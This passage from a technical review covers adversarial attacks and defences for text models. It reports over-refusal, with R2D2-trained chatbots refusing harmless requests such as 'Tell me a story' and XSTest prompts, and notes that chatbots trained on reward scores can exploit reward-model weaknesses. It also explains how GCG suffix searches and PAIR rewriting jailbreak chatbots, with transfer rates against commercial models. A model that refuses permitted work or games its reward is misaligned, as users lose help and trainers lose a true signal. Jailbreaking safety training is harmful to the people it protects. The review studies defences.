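Comparing the two models trained on the same four operations shows most clearly what gradients add. The model trained on white-box edits handled random edits about as well as the model trained on them, scoring 32.72 against 32.62. On white-box edits, it scored 31.94, while the model trained on random edits scored only 13.60. The pattern is the same for German and Czech. Training on the worst edits of a given type evidently also protects against milder ones, as the inequality for borrowed image perturbations would suggest.

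That protection did not extend to scrambled words, on which the white-box model scored only 7.78, barely above the ordinary model's 4.75. A single white-box edit leaves most of a word's letters in place, so the model could still rely on their order during training. The model trained on the three black-box noises had the opposite weakness, scoring 34.01 on scrambled words but 7.08 on white-box edits.

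White-box training had the higher overall average because two of the six tests used the same four operations as its training. On human errors, keyboard typos and scrambled words alone, the white-box model averaged 20.87, while the model trained on those three noises averaged 32.52.

The mixed model came close to the best score on every test except keyboard typos, which were not in its training data. It had the highest average for German (27.82) and Czech (19.99). It scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on unaltered French, so its robustness did not reduce translation quality there.

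Some differences between the models are unrelated to gradients. The white-box model also trained on unaltered text and received new adversarial examples on every pass, whereas Belinkov and Bisk's method replaces the original text with a fixed noisy copy. This may explain why the models trained only on black-box noise did worse on unaltered French. Those models also faced a harder white-box test, because Ebrahimi and colleagues added the models' training noise to the test sentences before making the white-box edits.

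The three black-box noises worked better than the white-box method against real misspellings. They also require no gradients, so someone who expects only typing errors could use them and avoid the white-box method's threefold training time.

### Transfer between translation systems

Ebrahimi and colleagues used one architecture and computed every white-box edit on the model they were testing. Their scores therefore measure robustness to unseen noise, not whether an edit made for one translation model also causes errors in another.

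*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) tested whether adversarial examples transfer to commercial translation services from models built to imitate them. Small edits meant to cause a specific mistranslation worked on the imitation models more than three quarters of the time, and 23% of them transferred to Systran. Examples from an ordinary translation model transferred to Google's service 8.8% of the time, about half the rate for the imitation model.

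An attack with a less specific aim could be very simple. Adding the German word "Siehe" (see) seven times to a text made Systran's translation almost unrelated to its original one, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two.

*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found moderate transfer between translation models, including one with a different target language. Examples that did more damage to the attacked model's translation transferred better. This is consistent with TextFooler's results, where edits that barely fooled the first classifier often failed on a second.

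### Typos and newer translation models

Random typos do much less harm to newer translation models than to older ones. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, altered a growing share of the words in a text and fitted a line to the loss of quality, measured with the learned score COMET. On unaltered text, an older English-to-French model and GPT-3.5 scored almost the same, at 87.74 and 88.83. According to the fitted line, swapping two neighbouring letters in every word lowers the score by 71 points for the older model, 19 for the open language model Tower and 4.5 for GPT-3.5.

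None of the open models had special training for robustness. Size alone does not explain the improvement, because a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as the older, much smaller one, while another with 1.3 billion did far better. Peters and Martins also found that the newer models coped better with noisy social media text. They did not test edits chosen by gradient, so newer models could still be vulnerable to those.

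Typos still lowered performance across tasks when Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open language models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. For a Gemma model with four billion parameters, raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered the average translation score from 35.35 to 29.68 with realistic keyboard errors, and from 35.47 to 24.21 with random ones. The gap was wider on school mathematics problems, where the model scored 38.8 with realistic errors and 12.0 with random ones at the 70% rate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen realistic errors in its training text. If so, ordinary training on large amounts of text has partly served as black-box adversarial training and, like it, helps most against familiar errors.

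### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models in 2026

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) made a similar comparison in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using three kinds of model that score texts. Their retriever has 110 million parameters. Their reranker has 600 million and reads the query together with each retrieved passage to improve the order of the results. Their reward model has three billion and scores a chatbot's responses. Developers use such scores to train chatbots.

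Success is easy to define for attacks on these models. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds when an irrelevant passage ranks first, and an attack on a reward model succeeds when a worse response scores higher than a better one. The edited text can be gibberish, as with the poisoned passages in the earlier retrieval experiment.

Three of the attacks edit the existing text. One makes simple edits, inserting, deleting or swapping characters and duplicating, deleting or swapping words. HotFlip uses gradients to replace tokens, and the third attack uses a separate language model to suggest words that fit the context. All three keep the 16 best versions of the text at each step and score 256 new candidates, for up to 512 steps, so the two black-box attacks can each need up to 131,072 queries. Two other attacks insert either an unrelated sentence or the search query itself.

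For training, Tamber and colleagues made a single simple edit, HotFlip swap or insertion at a time. For most of these examples, they added a penalty whenever the altered text scored higher than the original:

$$w \, \max\big(0,\; s(x_{\text{adv}}) - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the model's score and *w* sets the strength of the training. They also tried continuous perturbations, paraphrases, and a combination of everything except paraphrases. The table shows the average number of steps each attack needed at medium training strength, with failed attacks counted as 512 steps. Higher numbers mean a more robust model.

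| Training | Retriever, simple edits | Retriever, HotFlip | Reranker, simple edits | Reranker, HotFlip | Reward model, simple edits | Reward model, HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63 | 16 | 122 | 62 | 98 | 94 |
| Simple edits (black-box) | 161 | 20 | 270 | 106 | 256 | 176 |
| HotFlip swaps (white-box) | 66 | 18 | 202 | 178 | 226 | 258 |
| Continuous perturbations (white-box) | 80 | 17 | 168 | 76 | 148 | 123 |
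| Inserted text (black-box) | 64 | 16 | 112 | 52 | 163 | 142 |
| Paraphrases (black-box) | 62 | 16 | 114 | 55 | 128 | 118 |
| Combination | 163 | 24 | 273 | 151 | 276 | 272 |

Black-box training protected models against the white-box attack better than in the earlier text experiments. Training on simple edits almost doubled the steps HotFlip needed against the reward model, and it protected the retriever from HotFlip slightly better than HotFlip training did. For the other two models, HotFlip training was clearly the better defence against HotFlip. These comparisons are approximate because two methods labelled "medium" may not have trained the model equally hard.

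Counting the steps an attack needs also shows gains in robustness that its success rate can miss. HotFlip still succeeded every time against all the retrievers, regardless of how they were trained. On the news classifier, training on random edits had lowered HotFlip's success rate by only 2.5 points, but it may also have increased the number of edits an attacker needed.

The white-box attack HotFlip needed far fewer steps than simple edits against the ordinary retriever, but about as many against the ordinary reward model. Against that reward model, the black-box attack with a language model needed fewer steps than either, averaging 49. A step can change one character or a whole word, so step counts do not directly measure how much of the text changed.

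Training on edits did not reliably protect models against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the ordinary reranker's score 21.1% of the time. The rate was 23.0% after training on simple edits and 21.8% after HotFlip training, but 0.2% after training on insertions. Insertion training also helped the reward model resist edits, but it made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. In the translation model, too, protection did not reliably carry over between single edits and scrambled words.

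Combined training gave the best overall protection. It was about as good as insertion training against inserted sentences and usually the best against edits, although training on HotFlip alone protected the reranker better against HotFlip. Average performance on ordinary benchmarks rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, but fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. Combined training took nine hours for the reward model and 40 hours for the reranker, each on four high-end GPUs.

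A weak test attack can make these defences look much better than they are. With a search limited to 128 steps, simple edits succeeded 72.2% of the time against the ordinary retriever and 9.3% of the time against one strongly trained on such edits. With the full search, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78.0%.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three public reward models from the same family. Simple edits needed 198 steps on the model with one billion parameters, 347 on the one with three billion and 215 on the one with eight billion. As in the translation study, they attacked each model directly, so the results do not measure how well an example made on one model works on another.

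They tested the reward models in another way, by using them to train chatbots. A chatbot trained to earn high scores may find responses that score well without being good, so its training is in effect a search for the reward model's weaknesses. They trained one eight-billion-parameter chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had received the combined training. A separate language model compared their answers and preferred the second chatbot's 46.3% of the time and the first's 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The second chatbot also tended to drift less during training. The improvement is modest, but the reward model had not been trained against this kind of chatbot.

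## Optimised prompt suffixes tested on thirteen language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests. One white-box attack leaves such a request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short and usually nonsensical string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Some of its suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen, which led people to believe that such suffixes work on language models in general. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested that belief on 13 open models.

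### Searching for a suffix

GCG doesn't try to produce a particular answer. It only makes an agreeable opening more likely, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. With *r* as the request, *s* as the suffix and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ as the tokens of the opening, the loss is

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The search starts from a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about 600,000 single-token swaps are possible. GCG scores them all from one gradient, as HotFlip does for characters, and shortlists the best 256 at each position, or 5,120 in total. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model with each swap, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A full attack usually repeats this 500 times.

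HotFlip relied on the estimated scores alone. A later method, AutoPrompt, tested several candidates on the model, but only at one position per step. GCG tests candidates at all positions, a small change that made it much more successful. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG made the open chatbot Vicuna-7B (seven billion parameters) output an exact string 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

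To find one suffix that works for many requests, the attacker adds up the losses over those requests, and over several models if the suffix is meant to transfer to other models. The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the requests so far.

### Rewriting the request

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a black-box alternative. One language model, the attacker, writes a new version of the request, for example as a role-play. The target replies, and a third model judges whether the reply complies. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the reply and the verdict and writes another version. By default, PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, so it sends the target at most 90 queries.

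Most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt, so it depends less on refinement than its description suggests and more on trying many different rewrites. This may also keep its prompts from fitting one target model too closely.

### Transfer to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues made suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new requests.

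| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Several suffixes, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row makes the method look more effective than it is, because it counts an attack as successful if any of the suffixes works. Vicuna's developers had also trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues suggest made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target.

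Longer searches could reduce transfer. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then started to fall, even though the loss on the source models did not get worse. Extra gradient steps had the same effect on image perturbations made on ResNet-50.

Chao and colleagues compared the two methods by taking prompts that had worked on Vicuna and trying them on other models.

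| Made on Vicuna with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 7B | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (white-box) | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (black-box) | 52% | 27% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

These results support the common view fairly well. The rewrites transferred to more models than the suffixes did, perhaps because they exploit weaknesses that models share through similar training data. But neither kind of prompt worked on Llama 2 or Claude.

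### The test on thirteen models

Meade and colleagues used three sets of source models that had worked for Zou and colleagues: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and those two plus two sizes of Guanaco. They optimised three suffixes on each set and tested them on 13 models with 25 requests, the same requests they had used to optimise the suffixes. Reusing the requests should have made success easier, since the suffixes did not have to work on new ones.

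The researchers measured the gain, which is how much adding the suffix raised the share of requests that a model answered harmfully. The success rate alone would be misleading because, without a suffix, Koala-7B already complied with 32% of the requests and Llama 2 7B with none.

Six of the 13 models had received preference-based safety training, in which a model learns to favour the answers that people or another AI system prefer. The suffixes transferred very poorly to these six, with a mean gain of zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B. They transferred to some of the other models, such as MPT-7B, but OpenChat-3.5 resisted them even though it had no preference training.

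Optimising suffixes directly on the preference-trained models did not help. Suffixes from the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. The failure from 13B to 7B is weak evidence about transfer, because suffixes optimised on the 13B model hardly worked there either, with a mean gain of four percentage points. When Meade and colleagues optimised for both versions at once, two of the three suffixes failed completely on both.

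Suffixes generalised much better across requests than across models. On several models without preference training, a suffix that worked on the 25 original requests also worked on new ones, including some on quite different subjects.

### How far the refutation goes

The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of the earlier work, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team summarised its runs. In the reproduction, the best of three suffixes made on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 84.6% of the requests used in the search, close to the 88% Zou and colleagues published, but the average over the three was 50.0%. The best result matters more to an attacker who can make and try many suffixes, while the average better indicates whether a single search will produce a working suffix.

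The scoring also differed. Zou and colleagues' automatic score counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, which can greatly overcount successes. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a GCG success rate of 93.3% on a small Qwen model when scored that way and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful content. It may undercount successes, since it missed 47% of the successful attacks in a check by Chao and colleagues, but probably not by enough to turn widespread transfer into an average of zero.

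Meade and colleagues refute the claim that GCG reliably finds suffixes that work on most other models. They do not claim that no transferable suffixes exist. They tested only GCG and stopped each search after 24 hours, when some searches had still found nothing.

Later experiments also found uneven transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less strictly trained Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied a related attack, hiding instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Their attacks transferred to new tasks on the same model, but those made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

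### Training matters as well as architecture

The two Llama 2 models have almost the same architecture, so the failure to transfer between them suggests that architecture is not decisive. Meade and colleagues have better evidence from models of the same size. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on three sets of example answers, one of which included answers from the official chat version. The resulting models share the chat version's architecture and differ only in their weights.

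On requests without a suffix, the three models looked almost as safe as the chat version, complying with 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% on average across five test sets, compared with 0% for the chat version. Yet GCG overcame them within the first few steps, while the chat version was much harder to attack, so copying a robust model's refusals evidently did not make them as robust.

Meade and colleagues associate that robustness with preference training, but the chat version's training probably differed in many other ways. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Risk Under Pressure*, where they attacked four versions of the 8B model Tulu 3, saved at successive stages of training. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on every request to the base model and on 31% of requests after fine-tuning on example answers. The rate rose to 52% after preference training and 54% after a final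 stage of reinforcement learning.

The same paper compares Qwen3-4B with a version given further safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original to 75% on the retrained version, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Of two models with the same architecture, one can therefore be more vulnerable to PAIR and the other to GCG.

### Whether white-box search is still faster

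White-box attacks on language models are usually slower than black-box ones, although in HotFlip one gradient replaced thousands of trial swaps. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR, a black-box attack, needed 10 queries per success on Vicuna and 56 on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 256,000 for GCG, a white-box attack. PAIR took 34 seconds on average and GCG took 1.8 hours. PAIR also succeeded more often on Vicuna, with 88% of requests against GCG's 56%, but on Llama 2 the rates were only 4% for PAIR and 2% for GCG.

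The counts for GCG and PAIR aren't directly comparable, because GCG's is its full budget of 500 steps with 512 candidates each, while PAIR's is an average over successful attacks. PAIR's time of 34 seconds also doesn't account for much of the hardware involved, since PAIR can use models that run on someone else's computers.

Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted the arithmetic operations performed by the target, the attacker model and the judge. The table gives the average number of operations per request needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions (TFLOPs). The fixed templates are ready-made wrappers, such as a role-play or an encoding, chosen at random.

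| Target | GCG | PAIR | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

GCG needed about five times as much computation as PAIR on the Tulu base model and ten times as much on the largest Qwen model, but a similar amount on the smallest Qwen model. GCG runs every candidate through the target, so its computation grows with the target's size, while much of PAIR's comes from the attacker and judge models, which stay the same for every target. The templates, which involve no search, needed the least computation in every row.

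The paper's compute ratios are more trustworthy than its totals. Its formula implies that a single GCG step on an 8B model should take roughly 200 to 290 TFLOPs, well above the 59.3 reported for the Tulu base model. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives 330 TFLOPs for a GCG step on a similar model and 97 for a PAIR step, a ratio of 3.4.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also ran a much reduced version of GCG, with ten steps and 128 candidates per step. A full run would succeed more often but use far more computation.

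GCG looks better than PAIR when the attacker uses one suffix for many requests. A search over 25 requests can take up to 6.4 million runs of each source model, but the attacker can then reuse the suffix on new requests. PAIR has to start again for each one. The attacker can also run the GCG search on a small surrogate model. Ehghaghi and colleagues made suffixes on the 0.5B Qwen model and got a 15% success rate on Qwen3-8B. More computation did not seem to improve that rate.

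Which unit of effort to count depends on what limits the attacker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) argues for counting calls to the target, since each gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. By that measure, PAIR takes more effort, at a few dozen queries, than a suffix made on a surrogate, which requires almost no calls to the target until the attacker uses it.

### Why the gradient is a poor guide

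Computing the gradient accounts for only about 2% of the search compute in a GCG step, according to Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula. Nearly all the rest goes to testing candidates, because the gradient's predictions are too unreliable to use without checking.

As with HotFlip, the gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but swapping tokens in a language model is a large change, from one token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) to another's. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which presents a related search method, points out that the prediction is most accurate close to the starting point. There may be no real token that close.

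The scoring rule makes this worse. GCG predicts the benefit of a swap by multiplying the steepness of the loss by the length of the jump and by the jump's alignment with the downhill direction. If the steepness is 1, a jump of length 1 with an alignment of 0.9 scores 0.9, while a jump of length 5 with an alignment of 0.3 scores 1.5. GCG ranks the second swap higher, although it points mostly sideways and goes much further from where the prediction is reliable. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this preference for long, badly aimed jumps as a basic flaw in GCG.

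The result also depends heavily on where the search starts. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG for a different purpose, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. Searches run in parallel often ended with drastically different losses. For images, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 random restarts all ended at similar losses.

Prompt suffixes are hard to optimise because they must consist of real tokens. Zou and colleagues found it relatively trivial to attack a model with continuous perturbations, which can be adjusted in small steps along the gradient, but users of a public chatbot can only send text.

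Larger models may be even harder to attack. Tan and colleagues measured GCG success rates of 62.6% on a 0.5B model, 39.9% on a 1B model and 4.0% on a 20B model, and suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces. The three models come from different developers, so differences in safety training may explain much of the gap. Ehghaghi and colleagues' comparison within the Qwen2.5 family is less affected by this problem, and it found a smaller drop, from 99% at 0.5B to 73% at 7B.

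Black-box search avoids the problem by having a language model propose whole sentences. Hofer and colleagues ran experiments on hidden instructions in which a method related to PAIR succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. They attribute the gap to GCG's optimisation being unstable with a reasonable amount of compute.

### What counts as a small change

GCG leaves the request intact and adds about 20 tokens, while PAIR may replace every word. GCG, the white-box attack, therefore usually changes fewer tokens, which fits the common view, but its nonsense suffix is easier to notice than PAIR's fluent rewrite.

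Chao and colleagues tested this with a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns an unusually low probability. On Vicuna, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 3% and PAIR's from 88% to 81%. The difference was smaller on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's rate fell from 51% to 17%. A second defence, SmoothLLM, makes random character changes to several copies of the prompt. It also weakened GCG more than PAIR, lowering their success rates on Vicuna to 5% and 39%. Neither attack had been adapted to the defences, and a suffix search that also penalised improbable text might get past the filter more often.

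Attacks on classifiers must limit how much they change the input so that the correct answer stays the same. An attack on a model's refusals can add any amount of text and still reveal a real failure because, as Zou and colleagues point out, no added text should make the model comply with a request it should refuse.

An adversarial prompt has to preserve what the user is asking for. A suffix does this almost automatically because it leaves the original request unchanged. PAIR rewrites the request, and the rewrite can become a milder question that the model is right to answer. Counting PAIR's successes therefore depends on a judge that can tell whether the reply contains what the user originally asked for.

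## Language models trained on suffixes, paraphrases or both

A developer who wants a chatbot to keep refusing harmful requests can train it on GCG's suffixes, on rewritten requests, or on both. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on several open models, mainly Zephyr-7B, which ordinarily complies with most harmful requests. As in the translation experiment, a mix of white-box and black-box examples gave the best overall protection. One of the other models looked robust partly because it also refused harmless requests.

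### The training objective

Each harmful request in the training data comes with a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." An attack turns the request into an altered version $\hat{x}$. With *x* and *y* as an ordinary request and its answer, training lowers the average of

$$L = \log p(y_h \mid \hat{x}) - \log p(y_r \mid \hat{x}) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term moves the model away from the harmful answer, the second moves it towards the refusal, and the third keeps it useful for ordinary conversation. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of objective in *HarmBench* and found the third term necessary, because without it a model can do well by refusing everything.

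Four training methods use this objective and differ in how they make $\hat{x}$. Mazeika and colleagues' R2D2 adds a GCG suffix, running only five of GCG's usual 500 steps at a time. Training a seven-billion-parameter model still took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids the slow search for real tokens by adding a small vector to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token. During training, it uses ten gradient steps to find vectors that make the harmful answer more likely.

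In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced CAT, which by their count needs 20 forward and backward passes per example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. They timed one weight update at 3.2 seconds for CAT and 1,568 seconds for R2D2. The R2D2 time seems too high, since its 2,000 updates would then take about 870 GPU-hours instead of 128. Dékány and colleagues put the training costs at $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2, so the practical saving may be closer to tenfold.

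PAP-AT, the black-box method, trains on paraphrases. Another language model rewrites each request using one of 40 persuasion strategies chosen at random, for example by adding a personal story or presenting the request as a way to improve security. The paraphrases for a whole training run cost less than a dollar.

MixAT, the new method, perturbs the embeddings of paraphrases. With *R*(*x*) as the set of paraphrases of a request and ε as the limit on the perturbation δ, its set of possible examples is

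$$\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

By default, MixAT starts about half of its training batches from paraphrases and the rest from the plain requests, as in CAT. A paraphrase can be far outside the small region that CAT searches around the original request, so MixAT centres the region on the paraphrase and starts the gradient search there.

### Results on Zephyr

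Dékány and colleagues tested each model with plain requests and six kinds of attack. They calculated a worst-case score, the share of requests on which at least one of these worked. If only two attacks work, one on four of 40 requests and the other on four different ones, each has a success rate of 10%, but the worst-case score is 20%. The table gives the worst-case score and the success rates of four attacks.

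| Training | GCG suffixes | Paraphrases | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 (white-box suffixes) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT (white-box perturbations) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| PAP-AT (black-box paraphrases) | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
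| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

R2D2, which trains on suffixes, stopped suffixes but not paraphrases. PAP-AT, which trains on paraphrases, stopped those and also protected against PAIR, another method that rewrites requests, but GCG suffixes still succeeded 55% of the time. CAT protected well against suffixes without training on any, but much less well against rewritten requests.

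R2D2's results are not quite directly comparable with those of the other methods. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, its developers started from the base model Mistral-7B, whereas the other methods started from Zephyr, a finished chatbot made from Mistral-7B.

MixAT's advantage comes partly from combining paraphrasing and perturbation in the same example. Dékány and colleagues also trained models on a mix of paraphrases and perturbed plain requests, with no perturbed paraphrases. They varied the share of paraphrases from 10% to 90%, and MixAT had the lower worst-case score at eight of the nine settings. Generating examples during training also helped. When they made all the examples in advance on the untrained model, MixAT's worst-case score rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B.

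The main test had only 40 requests. Attacks succeeded on six of them (15%) against MixAT and on three (7.5%) against the version with added suffixes. Repeating the attacks on the same CAT model gave worst-case scores of 70%, 40% and 55%, while MixAT's stayed between 12.5% and 17.5%. So MixAT's lead over CAT is convincing, but the extra gain from suffixes could be chance.

MixAT also did better than CAT in a larger test of 240 requests, which left out GCG and human-written jailbreaks. The worst-case score was 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The same attacks had broken none of the original 40 requests on MixAT, so the smaller test somewhat overstated MixAT's safety.

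The models in the main test also ran compressed to four bits per weight. When Dékány and colleagues trained and tested without compression, the worst-case score was 90% for CAT and 22.5% for MixAT.

### Robustness or general refusal

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect robustness score, so Dékány and colleagues also used two sets of harmless requests. The first has 40 simple requests phrased like those in HarmBench, such as "Tell me a story". The second, XSTest, has 250 requests designed to reveal whether a model refuses too readily.

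| Training | Simple requests answered | XSTest requests answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 98.8% | |
| R2D2 | 30.0% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 97.5% | 50.8% | $20 |
| PAP-AT | 97.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 97.5% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 92.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 refused most of the harmless requests in both sets. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Harmful requests in the training data are usually commands, so the model seems to have learned, in part, to refuse commands. This may help explain why GCG suffixes, which leave the command in place, never worked against R2D2, while paraphrases, which usually change the wording, often did.

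The same problem appeared when Dékány and colleagues replaced the HarmBench requests with 40 harmful ones from XSTest. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 rose from 7.5% to 87.5%. None of the attacks they tried on the new set worked against MixAT.

PAP-AT kept 94% of the XSTest answers, so learning to refuse disguised harmful requests need not make a model refuse harmless ones. MixAT's figure is less certain because three training runs gave 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. One version of MixAT that perturbed paraphrases but not plain requests answered 93.6% and had a worst-case score of 12.5%. This looks better than the default, but it may be due to chance, since a version with 90% paraphrases answered only 53.6%.

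MixAT cost less to train than CAT, mainly because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760. CAT did no better when trained for a similarly small number of steps, with a worst-case score of 75%. Adding GCG suffixes made MixAT nearly eight times as expensive, although only 10% of the examples had suffixes and each suffix search ran for 100 steps instead of 500.

### Llama, Qwen and Mistral

The ranking was similar on larger models. The table gives the worst-case scores.

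| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| PAP-AT | 70.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 15.0% | 5.0% | not tested |

MixAT reduced helpfulness more on these models than on Zephyr. The ordinary models answered at least 98% of the XSTest requests, but after MixAT training Llama 3 answered only 40.0%, the smaller Qwen model 40.4% and the larger one 47.2%. Some of the low attack success rates may therefore reflect general refusal. MixAT was also much less robust on Mistral-7B, where the worst-case attack success rate was 52.5% and GCG alone succeeded 40% of the time.

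Black-box training was also unreliable. After PAP-AT, even paraphrases succeeded 35% of the time against the larger Qwen model, and human-written jailbreaks succeeded every time.

Altering the numbers in a model's hidden layers instead of its input embeddings gave mixed results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Their published Llama 3 model had a worst-case score of 40%, but Dékány and colleagues got 67.5% when they retrained one with the public code. On Zephyr, they could lower the score to 52.5% only by damaging the model so badly that its accuracy on easy science questions fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. They may not have found the right settings.

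### Transfer between defended models

Dékány and colleagues also tested Llama 3 with prompts made on the ordinary, CAT and MixAT versions of Zephyr. On the ordinary Llama 3, none of these sets of prompts did better than the plain requests, which worked 25% of the time.

Against a Llama 3 model trained with CAT, PAIR prompts succeeded 17.5% of the time when made on the ordinary Zephyr and 45.0% when made on the CAT version. GCG suffixes made on the same CAT version never succeeded. The two CAT models evidently shared a weakness to certain rewrites, which the black-box PAIR prompts exploited and the white-box GCG suffixes did not. Adversarially trained image networks had also been good sources of adversarial examples for one another.

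No prompt transferred from Zephyr worked on the MixAT version of Llama 3, while GCG run directly on that model succeeded 22.5% of the time. The model therefore remained vulnerable mostly to attackers who have its weights. A surrogate more similar to the target than Zephyr might still produce suffixes that transfer.

### Why perturbing embeddings helps against suffixes

The inequality that explained white-box training for images covers only changes within the permitted set. CAT makes small changes to existing tokens, whereas a suffix adds new ones, so the inequality does not explain CAT's success against suffixes.

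The gradient attack itself seems to matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Gemma with a related method but left out the perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. With ten-step perturbations it fell by 52.5 points, from 70% to 17.5%, and with one-step perturbations it fell by 62.5 points. They tested the one-step version only with GCG, which also relies on gradients, so they can't rule out that the training bent the loss surface in a way that hid the model's weakness, as one-step training had done on ImageNet.

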